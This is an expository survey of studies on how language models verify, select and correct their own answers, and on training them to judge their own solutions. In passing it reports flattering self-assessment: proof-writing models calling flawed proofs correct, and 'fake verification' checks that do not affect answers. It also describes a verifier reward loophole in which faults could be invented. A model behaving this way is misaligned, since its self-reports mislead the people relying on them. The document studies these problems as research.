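*The Future of Facts*, a May 2026 study, tested this with 150 invented facts, such as "Hoibalbali" being the cure for "Blue Striped Axzazari" disease. The researchers trained eight open-weight models, from 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten differently worded statements of each fact. They then asked the models to produce the answer, to accept it when it was proposed, and to reject a wrong one. Every model learned to verify answers before it learned to produce them. The difference between the two abilities, called the factual generation-verification gap, usually closed with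 enough training, so it doesn't seem to be a fixed property of language models.

After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the original answers collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly. When the researchers instead trained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. Asked which team Messi plays for, a model could correctly answer "Inter Miami" and still accept "Paris Saint-Germain". Texts that report a change rarely add that the old statement is now false.

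The study found a similar gap in GPT-5.4 on old basketball scores. For games from around 2013, the model produced the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If these rates applied to its own answers, discarding the ones it rejected would raise the share that are right from 50% to 87%.

These results may not apply to self-verification, because the researchers supplied the wrong scores. In self-verification, the model itself found the wrong answer plausible enough to write. Plausibility mattered in another test from the same study, which asked models whether a certain song had held a certain position in the US charts in a given week. They were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the position a week earlier or later. More reasoning didn't close the gap, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both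 right and wrong statements.

### Judging one's own answers and those of other models

Lu and colleagues compared self-verification with verification by other models on nine benchmarks. Three use generated problems: sudoku, multiplication of 4 × 4 matrices, and 3SAT, where the task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The other six are GSM8K word problems, AIME competition problems, CSQA common-sense questions, GPQA science questions, and two groups of exam subjects from MMLU.

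The paper lists 37 models: 16 base models, which have had only pretraining, and 21 post-trained models, which have had further training to follow instructions or to reason. Its description of the set-up counts only 33 because it leaves out four of the base models, all from the Llama 3 family. The main comparison uses the 21 post-trained models, which come from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families.

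Each verifier saw a problem and what the prompt called a student's answer, reasoned about it, and gave a verdict. So when a model judged its own answer, nothing in the prompt identified the answer as its own. Lu and colleagues then averaged the results for three kinds of pair:

- *Self-verification*: the model judges its own answers.
- *Same-family verification*: it judges answers from smaller or larger models in its family.
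- *Cross-family verification*: it judges answers from models in other families.

Self-verification improved answers the least, and verification by a model from a different family improved them the most. More accurate solvers were no better at improving their own answers. They were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. In Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the stronger families, the gain from self-verification was close to zero.

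Part of this difference comes from whose answers the models were judging. A solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points. A strong model that verifies other families' answers also judges many weaker solvers, whose mistakes Zhou and colleagues found easier to catch. However, the DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on its own model's output, so some of the cross-family pairs were related. The advantage of cross-family verification might have been larger with unrelated models.

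To test whether similarity itself matters, Lu and colleagues compared the written solutions of 12 models by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The more similar the solver's and verifier's solutions were, the more often the verifier accepted wrong answers. In cross-family pairs, greater similarity was also associated with a smaller gain. A second measure of similarity, based on the probability that the verifier assigns to the solver's text, gave similar results.

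Verification helped most with sudoku, 3SAT, GSM8K and AIME, and less with questions that depend on knowledge and with matrix multiplication. The paper says it helped less with matrix multiplication because there is no shortcut for checking a product, but there is one. The row sums of the proposed product should equal the first matrix multiplied by the row sums of the second. For 4×4 matrices, checking this takes 16 multiplications instead of 64, and it catches any single wrong entry. The gain may therefore have been small because the models didn't use a good test, rather than because none exists.

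*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics, shows why it is hard to isolate a model's bias towards its own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were both worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's poor result on its own work may be due to errors that were hard to find rather than favouritism.

### When the model has already checked

Lu and colleagues also suggest that Qwen3 and DeepSeek gained little from self-verification because strong reasoning models already check themselves while solving a problem. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, which gained more from self-verification.

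Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 problems wrong at first, and its check can catch 30 of those mistakes without rejecting any right answers. If the model runs the check only after it has finished, it accepts 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Its false positive rate is 25%, and the gain in accuracy from keeping only accepted answers is 26 points. If it instead runs the same check while solving and corrects all 30 mistakes, it finishes with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones. When it checks them again, it accepts all 100, so the false positive rate is 100% and the gain is zero, even though the check has raised accuracy from 60% to 90%.

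A small gain on finished answers therefore shows that the model's check misses the remaining mistakes, not that the model is unable to check itself.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. A model can write "wait" without checking anything, or check its work without using any of the listed phrases. Training that makes a model check itself also changes other things. In the Qwen families, post-training raised both solver accuracy and the false positive rate for self-verification, which fits either explanation. A better test would be to turn off the same model's long reasoning and see whether verifying its answers afterwards helps more.

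It may also explain a conflict with an earlier result. *Mind the Gap* (2024) found that the relative benefit of self-verification grew with pretraining compute when the verification method was suitable. Lu and colleagues point out that this result came from older models. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) still describe recent models as weak at verifying their own answers, and try to improve this through training.

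### Choosing among a model's own answers

A model can also use its judgement to choose among several answers. Jain tested this in 2026 by sampling eight answers to each of 86 AIME problems. GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one right answer on 47 of the problems (54.7%), but picked a right one on only 36 (41.9%).

Self-selection still helped. Jain reports that it recovered 36% of the possible improvement over a single sample, which implies that a single sample was right about 35% of the time. With Gemini-3.5-flash, it recovered 43%. Jain also concludes that the gap widens as models become more capable, but this conclusion rests on two models, both from the cheaper end of their developers' ranges.

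In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), Qwen3-235B did worse when it selected among its own answers than when it took a majority vote. It produced 12 answers to each of the 674 olympiad problems in OlympiadBench and then scored them. The answer it scored highest was right on 62.2% of the problems, while the majority vote was right on 65.4%. At least one of the 12 answers was right on 79.1%.

*V1* (2026) has a model choose among its answers by comparing them two at a time in a tournament, and makes the most comparisons between pairs where the model is least certain. On programming and mathematics problems, this was up to 10% more accurate than judging each answer separately. This may be because it is easier to see that one of two conflicting solutions contains a mistake than to find the mistake in a single solution.

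### Checking by a second model

A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. Liu tested a panel of Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model solved the problem once without seeing the 12 candidate answers, and the panel's most common answer determined which candidate to select.

| Benchmark | Majority vote | Model scores its own answers | Panel of four models | Best possible choice |
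|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GPQA | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

The panel did best on all four, though on GPQA its lead over majority voting could be due to chance. The large improvement on AIME is based on only 30 problems. The panel's own most common answer was right on 70% of them, a higher share than Qwen3-235B solved, so some of the improvement could come from consulting better solvers. Liu ran further comparisons with models of equal accuracy and concluded that the improvement came mainly from the models making different mistakes.

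A panel can't warn anyone about a mistake that all its members share. Liu gives a formula for the probability that all $M$ models agree on the same wrong answer:

$$s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

Here $a$ is the models' average accuracy, $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, and $s$ is the probability that a model gives the most tempting wrong answer when it is wrong. If four models are each right 60% of the time, $s = 0.5$, and their errors are independent, all four are wrong on 2.6% of problems and agree on a wrong answer on 0.16%. If the correlation is 0.5 instead, these figures rise to 19% and 1.2%. In Liu's data, the four models never all agreed on a wrong answer to an AIME problem, but they did on 3% of GPQA questions and 14% of MMLU-Pro questions, most of which offer ten options.

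*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, one model may therefore become a less independent check on another's answers.

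The second model also has to be good enough. In Jain's test, a stronger verifier from another family raised the share of correct selections by 3.5 percentage points, and a weaker one lowered it by 2.3. The test had 86 problems, so these differences amount to three problems and two, and may be due to chance. Doguk Kim's *SIEVE* tested six small models on GSM8K and found that checking their own answers improved none of them. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a more capable outside verifier, accepted up to 89.5% of the wrong answers from one of the Gemma models. Google develops both Gemini and Gemma, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

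Weak verifiers can be more useful when combined. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 33 models to score answers from Llama 3.3 70B, and gave more weight to the more reliable scorers. They estimated reliability mainly from how often the scorers agreed, and used correct labels for only about 1% of the questions. This method's share of right selections was 13.5% higher than majority voting's. The estimate assumes that the scorers make mistakes independently, but results from Kim, Garg and colleagues give reason to doubt this.

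Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, studied longer pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean and then planted five errors in each. One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models.

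The measurements were also rough. A program matched the reviews to the planted errors by line number and keyword, and nobody checked its matches by hand. Many of Claude's reviews were in English, while the error descriptions were in Korean, so the program may have missed some of what Claude found. Since the errors were planted on request, the experiment doesn't show how well Claude would find mistakes it made without noticing.

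## Self-correction and training models to check themselves

When a verifier rejects an answer, the user still needs a right one. Self-correction is meant to supply it, but it can also change right answers to wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 problems right, then reviews its answers, correcting three of the ten wrong ones but changing six right ones to wrong. Its accuracy falls to 87%, even though it corrected 30% of its mistakes and spoiled only one in 15 of its right answers. An accurate model has few mistakes to correct and many right answers to spoil, so revision helps only if the model can tell right answers from wrong ones.

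### Critique and revision

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, used one model for three steps:

1. The model answers the request.
2. It reads its answer and writes feedback that names a specific fault and a way to fix it.
3. It reads the feedback and writes a new answer.

The model repeats the last two steps up to four times, stopping early if the feedback contains no further changes. In one example, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The feedback is that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula N(N + 1)/2, which the new program uses.

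Revision helped most on tasks where an answer can be better or worse in many ways. Judges preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue replies to its first ones 74.6% of the time. But on grade-school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and ChatGPT's from 74.8% to 75.0%. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Since about a quarter of its answers were wrong, it must have approved at least three quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, accuracy rose by more than five points, because the model could often repair a mistake once it was pointed out.

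### Answering the checking questions separately

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, replaced the general critique with factual questions:

1. *Draft.* A user asks for politicians born in New York, and the model lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Michael Bloomberg and others.
2. *Write checking questions.* One is "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
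3. *Answer them.* The model gives Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. *Revise.* The new list starts with Trump and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez.

The third step, answering the checking questions, works better if the model can't see its draft. If the model wrote in its draft that Clinton was born in New York, seeing the draft makes it more likely to answer "New York" again. With the draft hidden, the answer depends on what the model learned about Clinton in training.

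The table shows results for Llama 65B, an open-weight model. The figures for lists are the share of listed items that were right, and those for biographies are scores from an automatic fact-checker.

| Method | Lists of people by birthplace | Lists from Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 17% | 12% | 55.9 |
| Draft visible while answering | 29% | 15% | 60.8 |
| Draft hidden, one prompt per question | 32% | 22% | 63.7 |
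| Same, plus an explicit comparison with the draft | not tested | not tested | 71.4 |

Only about 17% of the people in the birthplace lists belonged there, but the model answered about 70% of the separate questions correctly. One likely reason is that a text about Hillary Clinton may well mention that she was born in Chicago, but few texts list all the politicians born in New York.

Much of the improvement came from deleting names. The version that did best on birthplace lists reached 36% precision. It reduced the average number of wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also reduced the average number of correct names from 0.59 to 0.38.

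The form of the question mattered too. On category lists, open questions gave 22% and yes/no questions 19%. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim in a yes/no question whether or not it was true. Hiding the draft can't supply knowledge the model lacks, and PerplexityAI, which looks up documents, still did better on very rare facts.

### Revision without outside feedback

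*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model can improve its reasoning without being told which answers are wrong. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again. The paper compared this with an earlier procedure in which researchers used the answer key to stop the model as soon as it was right.

| Model and test | First answer | After two revisions, no answer key | Up to two revisions, stopped by the answer key |
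|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

With the answer key, the model never replaces a right answer with a wrong one. On a multiple-choice test, the key also rules out each wrong option the model has tried. CommonSenseQA has five options, so two random guesses among the untried ones would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%. Most of the apparent self-correction on this test could therefore have come from the answer key.

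Other reported gains had different causes. Madaan and colleagues asked models to write a sentence containing many given words, and revision raised the score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues wrote a fuller first prompt, models scored 81.8% without revision and 75.1% with it. Huang and colleagues also tested debates, in which copies of a model criticise one another's answers. With nine responses per problem, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote scored 88.2%.

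Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, blamed some of the damage on leading prompts. In their example, GPT-3.5 correctly answers that you would find a snake in tall grass in a field. When told to "find problems" with this answer and improve it, the model changes it to a tropical forest. With neutral wording and a temperature of 0, self-correction raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA from 75.92% to between 76.00% and 76.49%, depending on whether the model gave its verdict before or after its reasons. If they used the same 1,221 questions as Huang and colleagues, that is a gain of one to seven questions. Neutral prompts prevented the collapse in accuracy, but the model still corrected few of its errors.

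*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) reports tests of GPT-4 on puzzles and planning problems. The model did much worse when it criticised its own solutions and much better when a sound external checker judged them.

### How rewards for right answers produce checking

Unlike the models in these experiments, DeepSeek-R1 was trained with reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning. During training it began checking its own work as it reasoned, although its developers rewarded only the final answer and the format.

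Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem. In eight of them it writes "wait" and recalculates a step, and six of these end with the right answer. Of the eight attempts without a check, two are right. The average reward is 0.5, so under DeepSeek-R1's method each right attempt gets a weight of +1 and each wrong one −1. The attempts with a check have a total weight of +4 and the others −4, so training makes checking more likely. The same process can reinforce backtracking, where the model abandons a line of reasoning and returns to an earlier step.

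This process can also reinforce checks that never correct anything. If a model tends to write "let's verify" when a solution has gone smoothly, attempts with that phrase will be right more often than average, so training will make the phrase more common.

*Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model trained only with rewards for right answers. The problem asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The model answers 222 and then writes "Let's verify". It writes that 222 is even and its digits add up to 6, and gives this as proof that 222 is a multiple of 30. These tests show only that 222 is a multiple of 6. A multiple of 30 must also end in 0, and the right answer is 2220.

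### Rewarding the model for judging its own solutions

Developers can also reward the verdict directly. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to a problem with a known answer.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one.
3. The model receives the problem and one of its own solutions, and judges whether the solution is right.
4. The program rewards the model if its verdict agrees with the result of the second step.

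Liu, Liang and colleagues call their version RISE. It trains the model on solutions and verdicts in the same update, with about one verification problem for every eight problems to solve. They tested it on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, comparing them with models trained only to solve. Averaged over five mathematics tests, the share of correct verdicts rose from 26.8% to 74.5% for the smallest model and from 46.6% to 69.2% for the largest. Solving accuracy improved much less, from 24.0% to 24.4% for the smallest and from 41.7% to 42.9% for the largest.

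The share of right verdicts can be misleading. A model that solves only 3% of the problems can judge 97% of its own solutions correctly by rejecting them all. The table's last column shows what a verifier could score by always giving the same verdict. Minerva is a set of university-level science and mathematics questions.

| Model and test | Problems solved after RISE | Right verdicts, trained only to solve | Right verdicts, RISE | Always the same verdict |
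|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 54.1% | 75.9% | 55% (accept) |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 2.9% | 5.0% | 85.0% | up to 97% (reject) |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 74.8% | 75.9% | 83.8% | 75% (accept) |
| 7B, Minerva | 34.6% | 37.3% | 48.6% | up to 65% (reject) |

The models trained only to solve problems had a share of right verdicts close to their share of right answers, which suggests that they accepted nearly every solution. On MATH-500, RISE taught the models to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones. On AIME, the large improvement may come mostly from the model rejecting more solutions. On Minerva, the 7B model's verdicts were right less often than they would have been if it had rejected every solution.

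RISE worked better when models practiced judging solutions they had just written. When the solutions came from a separately trained model instead, the models solved problems about as well but were much worse at verifying their own solutions. To verify its own work well, a model seems to need practice on the mistakes it currently makes.

*Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the reward so that always accepting solutions earns no more than always rejecting them. If six of eight solutions to a problem are right, accepting a right one earns 0.5 and rejecting a wrong one earns 1.5. A model that accepts everything or rejects everything averages 0.375, while one that judges every solution correctly averages 0.75.

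They tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. After training, the Qwen model judged its own MATH-500 solutions correctly 87.2% of the time, compared with 73.2% for the base model judging the same solutions. But the trained model solved 83.6% of the problems, so accepting every solution would have been right nearly as often. Together with the F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, these figures imply that it accepted about 414 of 418 right answers and about 60 of 82 wrong ones, for a false positive rate of 73% and a verifier gain of about four points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judging the same solutions, accepted about 49 of the 82 wrong ones.

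A verifier that accepts too many wrong answers can still help choose among answers if it is more confident in the right ones. Zhang and colleagues had each model solve each problem 16 times and gave each answer's vote extra weight according to the probability of "Yes" in the model's verdict. This raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 52.0% with a plain majority vote to 57.7%, but lowered the Qwen model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 21.7% to 19.0%. On MATH-500, the best setting for the extra weight raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 91.0% to 93.6%, but the improvement disappeared when the extra weight was ten times as large.

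### Training only the judge

In their February 2026 study of learning to self-verify, Chen and colleagues trained one copy of each model only to solve problems and another only to judge its own solutions, for 1,000 steps each. The judging copy saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so it couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict.

Training the models to judge improved their problem solving, but training them to solve problems did little for self-verification. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 21.7% of problems after training to judge and 20.2% after training to solve. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 38.4% after training to judge and 38.9% after training to solve, but the version trained to judge wrote only about a quarter as much text per problem as the other.

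Surprisingly, a model can learn to solve problems without any reward for solving them. Chen and colleagues think the judging copy learns when a check is needed and wastes less text on empty ones. A simpler explanation may be that a reward for right verdicts is partly a reward for right solutions, because models tend to check an answer by solving the problem again. Zhou and colleagues found this habit, and so did *S²R* (2025), another project to train self-verification. A model that checks this way may repeat its original mistake, so the *S²R* researchers asked models for checks that didn't re-solve the problem and used these as training examples.

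Combining the two kinds of practice worked best overall. When Chen and colleagues alternated between them, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 40.3%.

### Does a written check change the answer?

A model can write a check after it has effectively settled on an answer. Chen and colleagues cite earlier analyses that found that most spontaneous checks in reasoning models are "fake verification" and have little effect on the final answer.

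To test their own models, they took a Qwen model's reasoning on 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 rewrite the opening steps to include errors, and made the models continue from there. The copy trained to judge reached the right answer much more often than the base model did, while the copy trained to solve improved only slightly on the base model.

This is good evidence that practice at judging affects the outcome, because a model that followed the faulty steps would usually fail. However, GPT-4.1 inserted the errors, and a model may be worse at detecting its own mistakes. A model could also succeed by starting again without detecting the error.

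Liu, Liang and colleagues found that, among solutions containing words such as "verify" or "recheck", the 7-billion-parameter RISE model was right 6.5 percentage points more often than the model trained only to solve problems. This is weaker evidence, because the two models may use such words on different problems.

A more direct test would be to interrupt a model just before it writes "wait", make it answer immediately, and compare that answer with its final one. If checks matter, many wrong answers should become right and few right ones should become wrong. If the two answers almost always match, the model's answer was usually fixed before the check began.

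### Training a model to check proofs

A program can't grade an ordinary written proof by comparing its last line with an answer key, so in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians score model-written proofs. A complete proof scored 1, one with minor errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one scored 0. The researchers then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score.

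This reward had a loophole, because the verifier could predict the right score for a flawed proof while inventing faults. So the mathematicians also graded the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained a *meta-verifier* to check whether the faults in an analysis were real and justified the score. After they added its grades to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The meta-verifier also produced these quality scores, so some of the gain may come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier scores highly.

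The model that wrote the proofs had a similar problem. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The researchers changed this by rewarding honest assessment. Leaving out a condition on format, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the model's own score for it, and $m$ is the quality of the model's self-assessment, all between 0 and 1. If the proof is worthless and the model scores it 1, the reward is 0. If the model scores it 0 and describes the faults accurately, the reward is 0.24. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the best strategy is to find and repair the faults before answering.

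For hard competition problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then used the analyses to revise the best proofs for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90.

Mathematicians assessed the final proofs, so these results are also evidence of how well the checks work. The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed all 64 checks, and for the other problems the model typically identified real faults in its own work. The three competitions had only 24 problems in total, but this is much better than Huang and colleagues' results from 2023. Shao and colleagues also report that repeated revision improved proofs of problems from the 2024 Olympiad shortlist, but their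 own verifier graded those proofs.

### Other models' answers and other subjects

If a model has learned a general way to check mathematics, it should also judge other models' solutions better. Chen and colleagues tested this on solutions by a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The table shows the share of correct verdicts.

| Judge | Before training | Trained only to solve | Trained only to judge |
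|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

All three judges improved, so they had learned more than the quirks of their own solutions. But the advantage of judging practice over solving practice shrank from 16 points for the smallest model to less than one for the largest. Solving practice also raised the largest model's score by more than four points, which weakens the claim that learning to solve doesn't help with checking. Chen and colleagues didn't test larger models, so it isn't clear whether separate judging practice would still help them.

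All the experiments on trained verdicts described here used mathematics, and there is less evidence about other subjects. Zhang and colleagues note that their method still needs testing on programming and on tasks where a model takes actions. *S²R* reports that its method also works on general tasks such as MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. But a model can get more answers right in a new subject because it reasons better, not because it checks itself better, so a test of whether self-checking transfers should also report how many right and wrong answers the model accepts.

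### Where the right verdicts came from

A model trained to check its own answers can do so without an answer key, but the training relied on one. In RISE and in Zhang and colleagues' method, a program compared solutions with known answers, and those comparisons determined which verdicts earned a reward. Chen and colleagues used reference answers in the same way.

DeepSeekMath-V2 went furthest in replacing outside labels. Its last two rounds of training used no human labels for new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and meta-verification checked whether the faults it reported were real. If no analysis found a real fault, the proof was labelled correct. In spot checks, these labels agreed well with expert judgement. Still, the system had learned to recognise faults from the mathematicians' earlier scores. If every analysis misses an error, the proof is labelled correct, and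 training then teaches the verifier to accept that error.

A model trained on problems with known answers may still learn a general test that works on new problems, just as it may learn a general procedure for multiplication from short examples. But two of the methods give the model no practice in judging solutions to problems that it always gets wrong. Chen and colleagues discard a problem if all the model's solutions to it are wrong. Under Zhang and colleagues' reward, if all eight solutions are wrong, the model gets zero reward for rejecting one of them.

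## How self-checking changes when the task or context is unfamiliar

In training, a model usually practises checking on one problem at a time, with all necessary information in the prompt and a single right answer. In use, the same problem may appear late in a long conversation, with a detail changed or a number missing. Researchers have varied these conditions separately. Most experiments measure only whether the answers stay right, but a few examine the checks themselves.

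### A familiar problem in a new context

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, tested self-checking directly by placing standard problems in unusual contexts. Five reasoning models attempted 400 olympiad problems and the GPQA Diamond science questions under four conditions. The problem came alone, after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, after an unrelated problem in the same chat, or together with a second problem. The table gives accuracy for some of the models and, in brackets, the average number of reasoning tokens per problem.

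| Model and test | Alone | After Shakespeare | After an earlier problem | With a second problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, olympiad | 74.5% (28,771) | 67.8% (16,415) | 67.0% (17,404) | 62.4% (20,165) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, olympiad | 82.8% (23,090) | 80.3% (19,879) | 82.5% (21,693) | 67.0% (13,653) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPQA | 89.6% (12,927) | 89.6% (10,922) | 88.7% (3,334) | 89.4% (7,918) |
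| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 78.3% (10,762) | 57.6% (3,711) | 72.5% (4,476) | 64.0% (7,466) |

Across all five models, the extra material shortened the reasoning in 29 of 30 comparisons and lowered accuracy in 29. However, the size of the reduction did not reliably predict how much accuracy fell. The largest reduction was 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash on GPQA after an earlier problem, but accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so most of the missing text had contributed little. When gpt-oss-120b's reasoning shrank by 66%, its accuracy fell by 21 points.

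Most of the missing text came from the part where a model would check its answer. With Shakespeare in the prompt, Qwen3-32B's reasoning on MATH-500 was 12% shorter before it first stated a candidate answer and 36% shorter afterward.

The model might have checked less because its earlier reasoning was already different. To test this, Rodionov and colleagues took nearly finished reasoning, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 new ones with different amounts of irrelevant text in the prompt. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens in 21% of cases with no irrelevant text, 26% with 128 tokens of it, and 46% with 16,000. The share of continuations containing "wait" fell from 11% with no irrelevant text to 5% with 16,000 tokens. The reasoning up to the cut was identical, so the irrelevant text must have caused the difference.

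This result varies between models. When the researchers repeated the test on Gemma 4 31B, using reasoning it had written with a Shakespeare play in the prompt, the model stopped in 16% of cases whether or not the play was still there. The figure rose to 33% when the chat contained an earlier problem.

The context also changed how confident Qwen3-32B was in the same unfinished solutions to mathematics problems. It gave its highest rating, "almost certain", to 41% of solutions when the problem stood alone and to 85% when 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text from Shakespeare came first. The added text couldn't make a solution more likely to be right, so the extra confidence had no basis.

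Telling a model to check again helps only partly. The researchers added "Wait, let's check everything again" to reasoning that Gemma had written with a Shakespeare play before the problem in its prompt. Its accuracy on the olympiad problems rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the play still in the prompt. It rose to 71.8% with the play removed, close to the 72.7% Gemma scored on the problems alone. So Gemma's checks seem to have been less effective in the unfamiliar context, as well as less frequent. Qwen3.5-27B showed a difference in the same direction, but of less than a percentage point.

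Training can restore the length of a model's reasoning without fully restoring its accuracy. After further training on examples with irrelevant text, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model reasoned at almost its normal length when Shakespeare text came before the problem. The added text still lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 96.1% to 93.8%, compared with a drop from 94.5% to 91.4% before the extra training.

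The problems in these experiments were of a familiar kind, and the models could solve most of them. Text unrelated to the problem may therefore keep a model from using any general checking procedure it has learned.

### A familiar problem with changed details

Changing the problem itself, even slightly, is a harder test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 136 families of four closely related questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Eighteen models answered each question six times. The results measure accuracy and consistency, not self-checking, but they show what kinds of mistakes a check would have to catch.

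The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The stricter score is the probability that four tries at each of the four questions in a family are all right:

$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

Here $c_j$ is the number of right answers in six tries at question $j$. If a model makes one mistake in its 24 tries at a family, its score for that family is 5/15, or one third. The five best models averaged 86%.

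That is a drop of about 11 points. It would have been much larger if each try had carried an independent 3% chance of error, because all 16 tries would then succeed only 61% of the time. The models did better because they tended to get the same few questions wrong repeatedly. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right on 97.8% of single tries and got at least one of four tries right on 97.9% of questions, so a vote among its answers would correct almost no mistakes.

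A second model would often miss the same mistakes. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question. The models got that question wrong in 78 of 108 tries, compared with 11 of 324 tries for the other three questions combined.

In 8% of wrong attempts, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false assumption, and missed the detail that the researchers had changed, as in the Monty Hall example. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to classify the mistakes, so percentages like this are approximate. They also chose questions that earlier models had failed, so the error rates don't apply to everyday use.

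*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares new problems with ones a model had certainly seen, which was possible because the developer of the OLMo 2 models publishes their training data. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, solved 90.1% of the grade-school word problems in its training data and 87.6% of similar problems outside it. When the names and numbers in such problems were changed, it solved 83.4%. Given eight attempts per problem, it got at least one right answer on 96.5% of the unseen problems and 95.4% of the altered ones. So the altered problems mostly made the model less consistent, and a reliable way of choosing among its answers could recover much of the loss. This comparison also measures only accuracy.

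### Why more reasoning helps little with misread images

In *Humanity's First Exam*, longer reasoning reduced mistakes in mathematics and rule-following far more than mistakes in reading images. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low reduced its strict score from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on tasks that depend on reading an image. Misread images accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

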